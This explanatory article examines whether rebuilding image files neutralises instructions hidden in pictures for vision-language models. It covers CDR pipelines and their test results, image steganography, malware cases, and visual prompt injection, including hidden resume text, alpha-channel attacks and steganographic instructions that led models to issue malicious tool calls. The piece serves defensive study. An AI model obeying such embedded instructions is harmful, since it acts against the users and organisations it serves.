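# Can content disarm and reconstruction of images neutralise instructions hidden in pixels for vision-language models?

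## How do a file sanitiser and a vision-language model each handle a picture?

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) is a way to make files safe without first deciding whether they are dangerous. A CDR system extracts the content the recipient needs, builds a new file from it and discards the original. The recipient may now be a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text or tool calls (commands to other software). A VLM can read text in a picture and sometimes acts on it.

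Suppose a supplier emails a scanned invoice to a company whose AI assistant reads incoming mail and enters invoice amounts in the accounts. The scan is a single A4 page, 1,075 pixels wide and 1,520 high. It passes through a CDR system at the mail gateway and then into the assistant's VLM. Perhaps nobody at the company will ever look at it.

### What an image file contains

To a computer, the invoice is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Three zeros make black and three 255s make white. This scan has 1,634,000 pixels, so the picture itself is a table of about 4.9 million numbers.

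Everything else in the file is the container. As Belkind, Dubin and Dvir explain in *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction* (2023), a JPEG file is a chain of segments, each starting with a two-byte marker that gives the type of data inside. Some segments hold the picture, while others hold metadata such as the date, the camera settings or the owner's name. PNG, the other common format, has a similar structure, with sections called chunks. The current standard, Adler, Boutell and colleagues' *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (2025), makes only four chunk types critical. The rest are ancillary and hold data such as text comments, colour profiles, timestamps and even the extra frames of an animation. A program that does not recognise an ancillary chunk can skip it and still show the picture.

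An image file can carry data that nobody sees when viewing the picture. Belkind and his co-authors cite a JPEG with working code in PHP, a language that web servers run, in the metadata fields for the artist's name and the description. Data can also sit after the end of the picture. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that archive programs start reading from the end of a file, so an archive appended to an image still opens as an archive, while a weak file-type check accepts the file as a picture.

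Decoding turns the stored file into a grid of numbers. A lossless format such as PNG returns exactly the numbers that went in, so a program can decode a PNG and save it again in an entirely new container without changing any pixels.

JPEG compression is lossy, and course notes from Brooklyn College describe its steps. The encoder first separates brightness from colour and averages the colour over small groups of pixels, for instance 2 × 2, because the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to convert each block's 64 values into 64 coefficients. One coefficient gives the overall tone of the block, and the others describe increasingly fine patterns, up to sharp edges and noise.

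JPEG loses information during quantisation, which comes between two lossless steps, the transform and the final packing of the data, according to a summary from WPI (Worcester Polytechnic Institute). The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step size of 40, a coefficient of 400 becomes 10, and decoding restores it to 400. A coefficient of 12 becomes 0, and the detail it described is lost. The step sizes come from a table tuned to human vision, and the rounding affects fine detail most, according to *What JPEG throws away*, an online explainer. JPEG therefore discards detail that a person is unlikely to miss but that a model may need. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to sending pictures to its Claude models, warns that heavy JPEG compression can also make text difficult to read.

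### What the sanitiser does with it

An antivirus scanner compares a file with what its makers know about malicious files. If it judges the file clean, it lets the original through unchanged. It can miss attacks that nobody has catalogued yet. Belkind and colleagues cite tests in which the best antivirus product detected 96.3% of samples, a rate they call insufficient.

CDR involves no verdict. The system decodes the invoice, keeps the grid of pixels, writes a new image file around it and throws the supplier's file away. It does this to every invoice, honest or not. An unknown exploit in the metadata disappears along with the harmless camera settings, because neither was on the list of things to keep. (Actual products add further steps, some of which alter the pixels.)

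Government guidance ranks the approaches in roughly this order. The Australian centre rates converting attachments to another format "Excellent" for security and antivirus scanning "Minimal". GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the information security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, also distinguishes conversion from sanitisation. Conversion to a new format separates the data from its presentation. Sanitisation removes suspect parts and leaves the rest in place, as when a filter strips the metadata from a JPEG, and the manual regards it as less secure. Image CDR is closer to conversion because it rebuilds the whole file. The chapter also recommends that people inspect some transfers by hand for suspicious content that software could miss, which it considers particularly important for image files.

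CDR can remove functions that users need, handles signed files badly, and leaves defenders with little record of what the attack was. Belkind and colleagues also concede that an attack may get through by a route the designers did not know about. All of this concerns harm to the computer that opens the file. In a photograph or a scan, the content worth keeping is the pixels, which are also what a VLM takes in.

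### What the model does with it

The assistant's software decodes the rebuilt file into a grid of pixels again, and little of the container reaches the model. Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata from images and that only the first frame of an animation is used. OpenAI's image input guide says that its models do not process metadata or original file names. The container may still have some indirect influence. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* says that the service corrects a picture's orientation, which image metadata commonly records.

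Next comes resizing. A model has a limit on the size of picture it can take, or on the number of pieces, and the service shrinks whatever exceeds it. The invoice has the dimensions of a worked example in Anthropic's guide. Neither side is too long for Anthropic's standard tier of models, but the page would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 pieces and the tier allows 1,568. The service therefore reduces the page to 924 × 1,307 pixels, then pads the bottom edge so that the pieces fit. Applying the published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI to the same scan gives quite different results from model to model:

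| Model, at default settings | Size after resizing | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 924 × 1,307 | 1,551 patches of 28 × 28 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | unchanged | 2,145 patches of 28 × 28 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra | unchanged | 1,632 patches of 32 × 32 pixels |
| GPT-4o | 768 × 1,085 | 6 tiles of up to 512 × 512 pixels |

Google instead sets a budget of tokens (units of model input) for each image. Google's *Media resolution* lists a default of about 1,120 tokens for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, with settings from 280 to 2,240. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, if the budget is smaller, the system shrinks the picture further before cutting it up. Some older open models shrink pictures much more. LLaVA 1.5, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes it, pads every image to a square and resizes it to 336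 × 336 pixels, which would shrink each side of the invoice by a factor of about 4.5. The model therefore often gets a different picture from the one that a CDR system inspects or rebuilds.

Open vision-language models, whose designs are public, may first divide a larger image into big square tiles and encode each one separately. They then split each tile into small patches that do not overlap. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels with three colours is a list of 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights to get a vector, a new list of numbers that represents the patch. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls this step flattening and linear projection. Further layers then mix each patch's vector with those of the other patches, so the vector for half a letter also reflects the word around it.

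Most designs then merge neighbouring vectors to save computation. For a tile of height H and width W, patches of P × P pixels and merging in groups of D × D, *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives the number of visual tokens as

N = HW / (D²P²).

A tile of 448 × 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches and 2 × 2 merging becomes 256 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also merges its vectors in groups of 2 × 2, using a small neural network, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 turns an 896 × 896 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of patch vectors, then averages these down to a 16 × 16 grid, which also gives 256 tokens.

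A final projection makes the visual tokens the same length as the word vectors, and the software joins both into one sequence. According to NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, Meta's Llama 4 uses special tokens to mark where the image begins and ends, and processes text and image in the same layers from the start. It doesn't need a separate optical character recognition (OCR) program to convert pictured text into machine-readable characters. In NVIDIA's example, the vector for a patch showing a road sign with the word "STOP" lies close to the vector for the typed word. The invoice is now a series of vectors next to the user's request to enter the amount.

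### Why the model may obey the picture

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and a badly written site runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database cannot execute the data whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token from all the tokens so far and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, or mark outside material as data. Both lower the risk, but they rely on the model having learned the distinction, which nothing enforces.

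Prompt injection exploits this gap. In direct injection, the attacker types into the chat to make the model ignore its developer's rules, as in an example from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the instruction in something the system will later process. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to sway the model that scores it. Visual prompt injection is a form of indirect injection in which someone other than the user places an instruction in an image, and the model follows it against the user's wishes.

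In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can tamper only with the image, not with the user's request, the developer's instructions, the list of tools or the chat history. Against commercial models, earlier methods that write an instruction into the image reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 18%, where ASR is the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The researchers suggest that models may get less training in following instructions through images than through text, and so may treat words in an image as data. The protection is only partial. The researchers' own attack, which adapts to the model's replies, made commercial models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 issue malicious tool calls in at least 47% of trials.

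### Five kinds of image-borne instruction

An attacker who wants to reach the assistant through the invoice has several places to put the instruction.

- Data in the container. The instruction is ordinary text in a metadata field, a comment or a block appended to the file. The pixels are innocent.
- Steganographic bits. Steganography hides data in a carrier so that nobody notices it and a matching decoder can recover it. The simplest method uses the last binary digit of each colour value. Changing a red value from 200 to 201 is invisible, yet a few thousand such changes can spell out a message.
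- Typographic instructions. The instruction stands in the picture as letters, whether plain, small or faint. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats "typographic attack" as an older name for visual prompt injection in general, but the two are worth keeping apart, since a picture can steer a model without containing a single letter.
- Adversarial perturbations. These are small pixel changes that an attacker computes to push the model towards a chosen output. They form no readable text. To a person the invoice looks normal or slightly noisy.
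- Content that appears only after resizing. Shrinking a picture replaces several pixels with one, and an attacker who knows how the software does this can arrange the large picture so that the small one shows something else. The effect depends on aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a coarse grid samples fine detail.

A CDR system that rebuilds the invoice always replaces the container, but it may leave the pixels unchanged, round their values through JPEG compression or compute a new pixel grid. Whether rebuilding stops an instruction may therefore differ for each of the five.

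## What does content disarm and reconstruction remove from an image file?

Researchers developed image CDR to stop malware, meaning code in a picture that ends up running on the recipient's computer. An attacker can put this code in the container, which a sanitiser discards, or in the pixels, which it must pass on in some form.

### Attacks that use the container

Belkind and colleagues tested their CDR system on 1,805 malicious JPEGs from VirusTotal, an online service that checks submitted files with dozens of antivirus engines. The collection gives some idea of what attackers put in pictures. Iframes, pieces of web code that load another page, account for 36% of the threats and PHP code for 26%. Trojans make up 9%, JavaScript and exploits 6% each, and ransomware 1%.

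Much of this is text that does nothing when someone views the picture but becomes dangerous when another program treats the file as something other than a picture. For example, a website that accepts profile photographs may run PHP code from a metadata field, giving the attacker access to the server. Code placed after the end of the picture works in much the same way, though a scanner can spot it fairly easily because the file is longer than the picture requires.

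A picture with a working archive attached to its end is a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched public reports of real attacks and found 15 attacks that used polyglots. They obtained 30 samples, and pictures were the most common disguise. A scanner that identifies a file as a JPEG may then check only for threats known in JPEGs. The researchers suspect this is why, in another team's earlier test, four leading commercial products missed all 199 malicious files that were both JPEG pictures and Java programs.

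In one of the attacks, in 2021, the North Korean hacking group Lazarus sent its targets a Word document containing a macro, a small program that runs inside the document. The macro saved a PNG picture to disk and converted it to BMP, an uncompressed format. The image data in the PNG was the compressed form of a file that was both a BMP picture and a script that Windows can run. Conversion unpacked the script, and the macro then ran it. This case is awkward for designers of sanitisers because the attackers relied on the change of format. PNG and BMP both keep every pixel exactly, so the conversion left the payload intact.

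Polyglots can also deceive people. Koch and colleagues describe a scenario in which a victim receives a bank transfer order as a PDF and signs it digitally. The file is also a valid TIFF image of the order, with a much larger sum. The attacker changes only the file's extension, so the signature remains valid, and the bank opens the image with the larger sum. CDR would defeat this attack because the rebuilt file has only one format. It would also invalidate the signature, which is one reason signed files are a problem for CDR.

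Other files exploit flaws in the program that opens them. An image header states the picture's width and height, and a program uses those numbers to reserve memory. If the numbers are false, the program may write past the end of the reserved space and overwrite its own instructions. Belkind and colleagues cite a flaw of this kind in Windows Media Player, which Microsoft described in a 2005 bulletin. A PNG with abnormal dimensions could make the player run code from the file. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, guidance from the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus warns more generally about data that contains two descriptions of its own size, because different parts of a system may rely on different descriptions. Errors of this family have caused critical vulnerabilities, including the Heartbleed flaw in encryption software.

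### Payloads in the pixels

Code hidden in an image's pixels cannot run by itself. Software already on the machine has to fetch the image, extract the code from the pixel values and run it. ESET's *Malware hiding in pictures more likely than you think* makes this point about Worok, a cyberespionage group that hid code in pixels but used the images only on systems it had already compromised.

*Jolly Jellyfish* (2022), a malware report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a similar case. Some versions of the Jolly Jellyfish program posed as a browser update. The program downloaded a BMP image from the web and read bytes at regular intervals from its pixel data. These bytes formed code, at most 1,900 bytes long, meant to bring in Cobalt Strike, a commercial hacking toolkit. The BMP was correctly formatted, so it would have passed a check of its structure.

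Mertens (2025), in *Example of a Payload Delivered Through Steganography*, analysed a cruder case. A malicious program fetched a PNG and read the red value of each pixel. Each value was one byte of a second program, from the XWorm malware family. The image was one pixel high and 31,744 pixels wide, with one pixel for each byte of the hidden program. It did not have to look like a photograph because no person needed to view it.

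Such cases are fairly common. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists 29 groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that have used steganography, mostly in images. It states that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique because it abuses ordinary system features. That is fair for defences that have to recognise hidden data, but a sanitiser can alter the pixels of every picture without recognising any.

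### Hiding a letter in three pixels

Jolly Jellyfish and XWorm used whole bytes, which changes colours noticeably. A more careful attacker changes only the last binary digit of each colour value, also called the least significant bit. Morley, in *Smudging the invisible ink*, research from the CDR vendor Glasswall, works through an example with a green pixel whose values are (50, 168, 52). The hidden message is the letter A, which computers store as the eight bits 01000001. The first three bits go into this pixel:

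| Colour | Original value | In binary | Bit to hide | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 00110010 | 0 | 50 |
| Green | 168 | 10101000 | 1 | 169 |
| Blue | 52 | 00110100 | 0 | 52 |

The red and blue values already end in the right bit, so only green changes, by one step out of 255, which is too small a difference for a person to see. The remaining five bits go into the next two pixels and change two more values by one. At three bits per pixel, the scanned invoice, with its 1,634,000 pixels, can hold about 613,000 bytes, enough for a long novel in plain text.

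JPEG compression easily destroys the hidden message. When JPEG separates brightness from colour, it rounds the results. For the altered pixel (50, 169, 52), the standard formulas give a brightness of 120 and colour differences of 90 and 78. Converting these back gives (50, 169, 53). Blue has risen by one, so its last binary digit is now 1, and the letter's code begins with 011 instead of 010. Even if the other five bits survived, the decoder would return "a" instead of "A". Quantisation then does much more damage. According to the Library of Congress' *JPEG Image Encoding Family*, typical settings make a file 10 to 20 times smaller, and the exact last digits are among the first details lost.

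Resizing also damages the hidden bits. Bilinear resizing, a common method, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the old ones around it. Suppose the green value 169 lies next to a green value of 172, and a new pixel falls three tenths of the way from the first to the second. Its value is 0.7 × 169 + 0.3 × 172 = 169.9, which rounds to 170. The last binary digit changes from 1 to 0, so the hidden 1 is lost. If resizing made the last digits across the picture random, an eight-bit letter would survive one time in 256.

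Some methods avoid the last binary digit for this reason. They may hide data in JPEG coefficients, in higher binary digits or in the differences between neighbouring pixels. A sanitiser that only targets the last digit would miss this data.

### The open pipeline, step by step

Few CDR products come with public code and test results. Belkind and colleagues published both for a system that takes JPEG files. If the invoice were a JPEG, it would go through these steps:

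1. The system checks that the file is a plausible picture. It rejects anything above 30 million pixels and anything that Aspose Imaging, a commercial software library, cannot read. This stops scripts that merely begin with the opening bytes of a JPEG, and headers with absurd dimensions meant to overflow memory. The invoice passes.
2. The system copies the RGB table, the grid of colour values, into a new image. Anything in the headers, in the metadata or after the end of the picture stays behind in the old file.
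3. It shrinks the picture to 97% of its size and enlarges it again with bilinear resizing. The invoice goes from 1,075 × 1,520 pixels to about 1,043 × 1,474 and back. Most values are now averages of their neighbours, which spoils messages stored pixel by pixel.
4. It applies a Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its surroundings, and then a sharpening filter, which restores contrast at the edges. The two filters disturb both the colour values and the relations between neighbouring pixels.
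5. It saves the picture as a PNG and then as a JPEG again, building a new file each time. This should break data that depends on how one particular format encodes pixels.

The researchers chose the settings by trial. Shrinking images to 99% of their original size destroyed 89.5% of the test messages, and shrinking to 98% destroyed 96%. Shrinking to 97% destroyed all of them, and going smaller only reduced image quality. The researchers also tried stacks of up to six filter layers and kept the pair that left the picture closest to the original.

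### Test results

The tests on malware used the 1,805 malicious JPEGs. The system rejected 213 as corrupt and rebuilt the other 1,592, and VirusTotal found no malware in the rebuilt files. The 100% success rate therefore applies only to files the system could read. Rejecting the rest is reasonable for a security gateway, and the GCSB manual likewise tells agencies to block files they cannot inspect.

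The researchers used three tools to hide messages in 3,283 harmless photographs. One tool writes to the last binary digit of each colour value, and another writes to JPEG's discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients. The researchers modified the third to write to the first binary digit, which is worth 128 steps of brightness instead of one, so the message visibly disturbs the picture. They chose this as a test that requires a drastic change to the image.

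They also compared their system with Detox, an earlier method that shifts all colours slightly along a curve. Detox replaces each colour value v with

W · v^(1/γ),

where γ is a number close to 1 and W accounts for transparency. With γ = 0.99 and no transparency, the altered green pixel (50, 169, 52) becomes (52, 178, 54). All three values are now even, and the hidden 1 is gone.

The table gives the share of files in which each method removed the malware or made the message unreadable. The last column comes from a separate test with data designed to withstand resizing.

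| Method | Malicious JPEGs | Last digit | DCT coefficients | First digit | Resize-resistant data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing alone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Filters alone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transcoding alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detox | 0% | 100% | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Full pipeline | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Resizing removed none of the malware, and the filters failed too, because both edit the colour values and leave the PHP code in the metadata. Transcoding succeeded because it writes a new file from the RGB table, so code outside the table isn't copied. Against this kind of attack, changing the picture adds nothing to the protection that rebuilding the file provides.

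The 0% figure is a slightly unfair measure of Detox because it seems to reflect only the colour formula. The full design also rewrites headers and blanks out script keywords. A plausible reason for the formula's weaker result on the first digit is that a colour value's first binary digit changes only if the value crosses 128, and a small shift along a curve rarely takes it that far. The green value above moved from 169 to 178, which changed its last binary digit but not its first.

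### The cost in image quality

Belkind and colleagues also measured how far each method changed the photographs. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for ordinary colour values is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e),

where e is the root-mean-square difference between the old and new values. It is expressed in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller difference. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and identical pictures score 1.

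| Method | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing alone | 41.2 dB | 0.995 |
| Transcoding alone | 37.6 dB | 0.969 |
| Filters alone | 37.0 dB | 0.975 |
| Detox | 33.6 dB | 0.996 |
| Full pipeline | 32.9 dB | 0.963 |

By the formula, 32.9 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 6 steps out of 255. The tool that hides messages in the last digit scored 69.5 decibels, which corresponds to an average change of less than a tenth of a step. The defence therefore altered the pictures far more than the attack had, but they still looked much the same. Detox has a fairly low PSNR but the best SSIM, presumably because it shifts whole areas together and preserves shapes and edges.

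The paper states that transcoding preserves the original quality because the system copies the RGB values, but its own measurement of 37.6 decibels shows that the values changed. The likely cause is the final JPEG save, since copying and the PNG stage are lossless. "Transcoding" can therefore mean an exact copy of the pixels or a new round of lossy compression, depending on the final format.

A system scores higher on both measures when it changes the picture less. The designers judged success this way because they wanted to destroy anything a viewer cannot see while preserving the visible picture.

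### How far the results can be trusted

The malware result relies on VirusTotal, a set of detection tools, although the case for CDR is based on the fact that such tools miss some malware. A clean scan shows only that the engines recognised nothing, so malware could still be present. The system's design is stronger evidence, because it has no step that could carry metadata into the new file.

Koch and colleagues reached the same result for the file container, using a different tool and a different check. Their tool, *ImSan*, loads a picture with the Python library Pillow and writes the image to a new file without any metadata. They ran it on 392 polyglots, inspected the resulting files by hand, and found that it had disarmed every one. Rules that search image files for foreign content had found only 82% of polyglots. The researchers had built the 392 files from harmless parts to imitate real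 attacks, and they did not test commercial CDR products or deliberate attempts to get round CDR.

The evidence on messages hidden in pixels is weaker. Belkind and colleagues counted a message as destroyed when the tool that had written it could no longer read it. Simple tools often fail after slight damage to the picture, but a message that is repeated or protected with error-correcting codes might still be recoverable. The researchers also mention hiding methods that resist compression.

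They tried one adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. They wrote a tool that gives each block of neighbouring pixels the same colour, so that averaging them leaves the colour unchanged. The data survived even when they reduced the picture to half its size, and the 97% resize had no effect on it. The filters, transcoding and Detox each destroyed it, which is a good argument for combining several steps. But the tool accounted only for resizing, so this did not test the whole pipeline against an attacker who knows all of it.

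Transcoding also has exceptions that are not reflected in its 100% scores. In some experiments, hidden data survived conversion directly from JPEG to JPEG. It also survived conversion from JPEG to SVG, a vector graphics format, and back. The researchers explain that transcoding depends on the two formats encoding pixels differently.

Converting a JPEG to another JPEG may leave hidden data intact if the sanitiser uses the same table of quantisation step sizes as the sender. For example, a coefficient of 400 that was first saved with a step size of 40 is unchanged by a second save at 40, so a message stored in that number survives. If the second save uses a step size of 30, the coefficient is stored as 13, which decodes to 390.

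Morley's experiments at Glasswall gave similar results on a smaller set of seven pictures, each in six formats. Overwriting the last binary digit of every value destroyed all messages that used that digit and none that didn't. A smoothing filter failed to destroy some messages in simple pictures, where neighbouring pixels are so alike that averaging barely changes them. Converting a lossless file to JPEG and back, or a JPEG to a lossless format and back, at a high quality setting worked against every hiding method. Morley judged the results visually indistinguishable from the originals, using thresholds based on one person's eyesight. Here too, a message counted as destroyed if it was altered at all when extracted.

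Besides metadata and pixel colours, Morley covers the palette, a list of up to 256 colours that some images contain. Each pixel is a number that refers to the list. An attacker can encode a message of up to 210 bytes in the order of the list and update the numbers to match, which leaves the picture unchanged. Glasswall shuffles the list to remove the message. This may not be enough, because a recipient who knows the sorting rule can put the colours back in order, so Morley recommends changing the colours slightly as well. A system that copies the RGB values into a format without a palette would discard the list.

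### Government guidance and the exposed decoder

GCSB (2025) advises New Zealand's agencies that converting data from one format to another can destroy "most malicious active content". Its manual's filtering chapter recommends converting all data that crosses a security boundary, including files inside other files. For example, a presentation can be turned into a series of JPEGs. The chapter also says that some formats, such as XML, do not benefit from conversion.

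Britain's newest guidance, the NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), rejects the idea of relying on a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the alternative as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust. The NCSC intends the guidance for organisations that expect targeted attacks with serious consequences, and is retiring its older design patterns for importing data.

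One reason for caution is that the sanitiser itself can be attacked. It has to open the hostile file to read the pixels, so it is the first program exposed to a malformed header. Belkind's validity check does not avoid this risk, since it relies on a software library to read the file. Koch and colleagues therefore recommend running ImSan in an isolated environment, and cite two vulnerabilities reported in the Pillow imaging library in 2022. A malicious image that exploited such a flaw could take control of the sanitiser during decoding, before cleaning began.

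An isolated decoder runs where it can reach nothing of value and passes on only the table of pixels. This table is simple enough to check. The invoice's table should be exactly 4,902,000 bytes long, so a receiving program can reject any other length. MITRE lists a comparable defence for whole files, which verifies that declared lengths, pointers and checksums match the contents. A separate program can then write the new JPEG or PNG from the table, and the assistant's own decoder opens that file instead of the one the supplier sent.

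## Which hidden instructions does reconstruction keep from the model?

Reconstructing an image protects the model only from hidden instructions that would otherwise have reached it. If the model never receives the image's metadata, deleting an instruction from the metadata makes no difference. Other hidden instructions do reach models, and some of them pass through reconstruction intact.

### Metadata, frames and thumbnails

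The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a job applicant who put more than 120 lines of code into the file data of a headshot to influence the AI that screened applications. The code was not visible in the photo. Claude or a GPT model would not have received it from a direct upload, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't pass image metadata to their models. The code could work only if the screening software extracted it and gave it to the model.

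Some applications have good reason to pass an image's metadata to the model. A photo library might send the caption stored in each file so that the model knows who is in the picture. The caption arrives as typed text, which, if Chen and colleagues are right, models follow more readily than words in a picture. An agent that can run code may also find the metadata on its own. If a user asks when a photograph was taken, the obvious step is to open the file and print its metadata.

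CDR works well against instructions in metadata, since both Belkind's pipeline and ImSan discard the metadata. But an organisation that needs captions has to let them through, and a caption can contain an instruction because it is free text, which a program can't check against a fixed format as it can a date. The protection also depends on the agent using the rebuilt file, and is lost if the application keeps the original upload in a folder the agent can open.

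The later frames of an animated image rarely reach the model, because Claude receives only the first frame and OpenAI accepts only non-animated GIFs. They would reach it if an application split the animation and sent each frame as a separate image. A sanitiser that copies one grid of pixels removes the later frames but keeps the first, which is the one Claude receives.

Thumbnails are more of a risk to people than to models. Many cameras store a small preview in the metadata, and nothing guarantees that it matches the main picture. Someone checking only the previews could approve a picture without seeing the main one. CDR removes the old preview, and software can make a new one from the main pixels.

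### Hidden text in documents

Suppose the supplier sends the scanned invoice as a PDF. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make the page searchable, and this text need not match the scan. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the service converts each page into an image, extracts the page's text and gives Claude both. An instruction in the invisible layer therefore reaches the model as ordinary text.

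A model may receive only the extracted text of a long document, with no page image to compare it with. According to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?*, Claude processes only the text of PDFs with 101 to 1,000 pages.

Word files carry the same risk. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, from the security company Trend Micro, reports that ChatGPT can read and act on text that Word's "hidden" formatting conceals from people. *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a simpler trick, a résumé with about 1,500 characters of white text on a white background that told AI systems to rate the applicant highly. The head of the company found the text, so this case shows that people try the method but not that it works.

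Image CDR does not remove instructions hidden in a document's text. It can rebuild the scan inside a PDF and leave the text layer unchanged. Document CDR has a harder task because it must preserve the text. Comments and text with Word's hidden formatting are labelled in the file, so a sanitiser can find and delete them, although a lawyer reviewing a contract may need the comments. White text on a white page is stored as normal text with a colour setting, so the sanitiser has to judge whether a reader could see it, which is the kind of judgement CDR's designers wanted to avoid.

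Flattening the page into plain pixels avoids the problem because it removes text that leaves no trace in the picture. But very faint text does leave a trace. Park shows an image that looks blank to a person but contains text that GPT-4o can extract.

### Transparent images

PNG and several other formats can store a fourth number for each pixel, called alpha, which gives its opacity from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). To display the pixel, a viewer blends its stored colour C with a background colour B:

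displayed value = α · C + (1 − α) · B.

Suppose the invoice has a logo with a soft shadow, and one pixel of the shadow is black at 40% opacity. On a white background, each of its colour values becomes 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 255 = 153, a mid-grey. On a black background, each stays at 0. Software that ignores alpha also gets 0 and treats the pixel as solid black. In a shadow the error is cosmetic, but across a whole image the stored colours can form a different picture from the one a person sees.

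In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) made 6,500 images that exploit this difference and tested them on 100 image recognition systems, 80 open-source and 20 commercial. Most systems discarded the alpha channel and recognised the stored picture. The 20 human participants thought the images were normal. *Exposing AI Oversights*, an article from the researchers' university, UTSA, gives two examples. ChatGPT identified an X-ray of a healthy hand as a dislocated one, and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, identified a city skyline as a dog catching a frisbee.

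Xia and Chen report a success rate of 100%, but this can hold only for systems that ignore alpha. In their slides, they list Bard and Google's Cloud Vision as exceptions that fill in a black or white background, and note that success depends on the system and the file format. The Bard example suggests that filling in a background isn't always enough, possibly because Bard's background differed from the viewer's. The attack works only on greyscale pictures or greyscale parts of colour pictures, and it cannot use JPEG, which stores no alpha. Xia and Chen's detector, which examines the distribution of brightness values, caught all the attack images. An attacker may find it difficult to avoid because it looks for a pattern that the attack needs to stay hidden from people.

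Other researchers have found the same weakness in GPT-4 Vision, object detectors and the image generator Midjourney (*Transparency Attacks*, 2024). In one example, people see an aeroplane and the AI identifies a baby carriage. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the attack to object detection in video.

These studies measured what systems recognised, not whether a model would obey words in the stored picture. Their results may also be out of date, since the AlphaDog researchers have been working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on a fix. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its image guide how it handles transparent areas, so a cautious operator would deal with them before sending the picture.

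The sanitiser's options have different effects on the shadow pixel:

| What the sanitiser does | Value in a viewer with a white background | Value for a model that ignores alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps alpha | 153 | 0 |
| Discards alpha | 0 | 0 |
| Flattens onto white | 153 | 153 |
| Flattens onto black | 0 | 0 |

A lossless copy that keeps alpha preserves the mismatch between what a person sees and what the model sees. Discarding alpha removes the mismatch but leaves only the stored picture, which is the one the attacker wants the model to see. Belkind's pipeline copies only the RGB table, which is safe for JPEGs but would have this effect on a PNG. Flattening onto white gives the model the picture that a person would have seen on a white background. Converting a PNG to JPEG requires either blending the transparent areas with a background or dropping alpha, so operators should check which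 their software does.

Flattening ensures that the model and human viewers see the same picture, but that picture may still contain an instruction. Black writing on a transparent area is invisible in a viewer with a black background, and flattening onto white makes it visible to the model and anyone who checks the rebuilt file. A human check is therefore more useful after flattening. Flattening can also damage harmless images, for example by making a white logo vanish against the white background.

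### Can a model read steganographic bits?

According to an article from United Nations University, steganography needs a recipient with the right tool or key, whereas specially crafted images make an AI agent issue a malicious command when they appear in a screenshot.

A vision encoder has no built-in way to read hidden bits. To recover the letter A from the three pixels in the earlier example, a program has to check whether each colour value is odd or even. The encoder starts by computing weighted sums of all the values in a patch, and a change of one step in 255 barely affects them. It is also unlikely to learn to distinguish odd values from even ones during training, because the difference has almost nothing to do with what a picture shows.

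The service often destroys the hidden bits by resizing the picture before it reaches the encoder. If the service keeps the original size, as Claude's high-resolution tier and GPT-6 Astra do with the invoice, the lowest bits of a PNG's pixel values could get through, but the model would still have no decoder to read them.

Pathade (2025), in *Invisible Injections*, nevertheless reports that models follow steganographic instructions. The study covered eight models, including GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model LLaVA-1.5, all now old. It used 200 instructions, 40 of which were benign controls. The overall success rate was 24.3%, with large differences between methods:

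| Type of instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden by a neural network | 31.8% |
| Hidden in DCT coefficients | 22.7% |
| Hidden in the lowest binary digits, improved method | 18.9% |
| Hidden in the last binary digit, basic method | 6.3% |
| Visible text on the picture | 8.2% |
| Benign controls | 2.1% |

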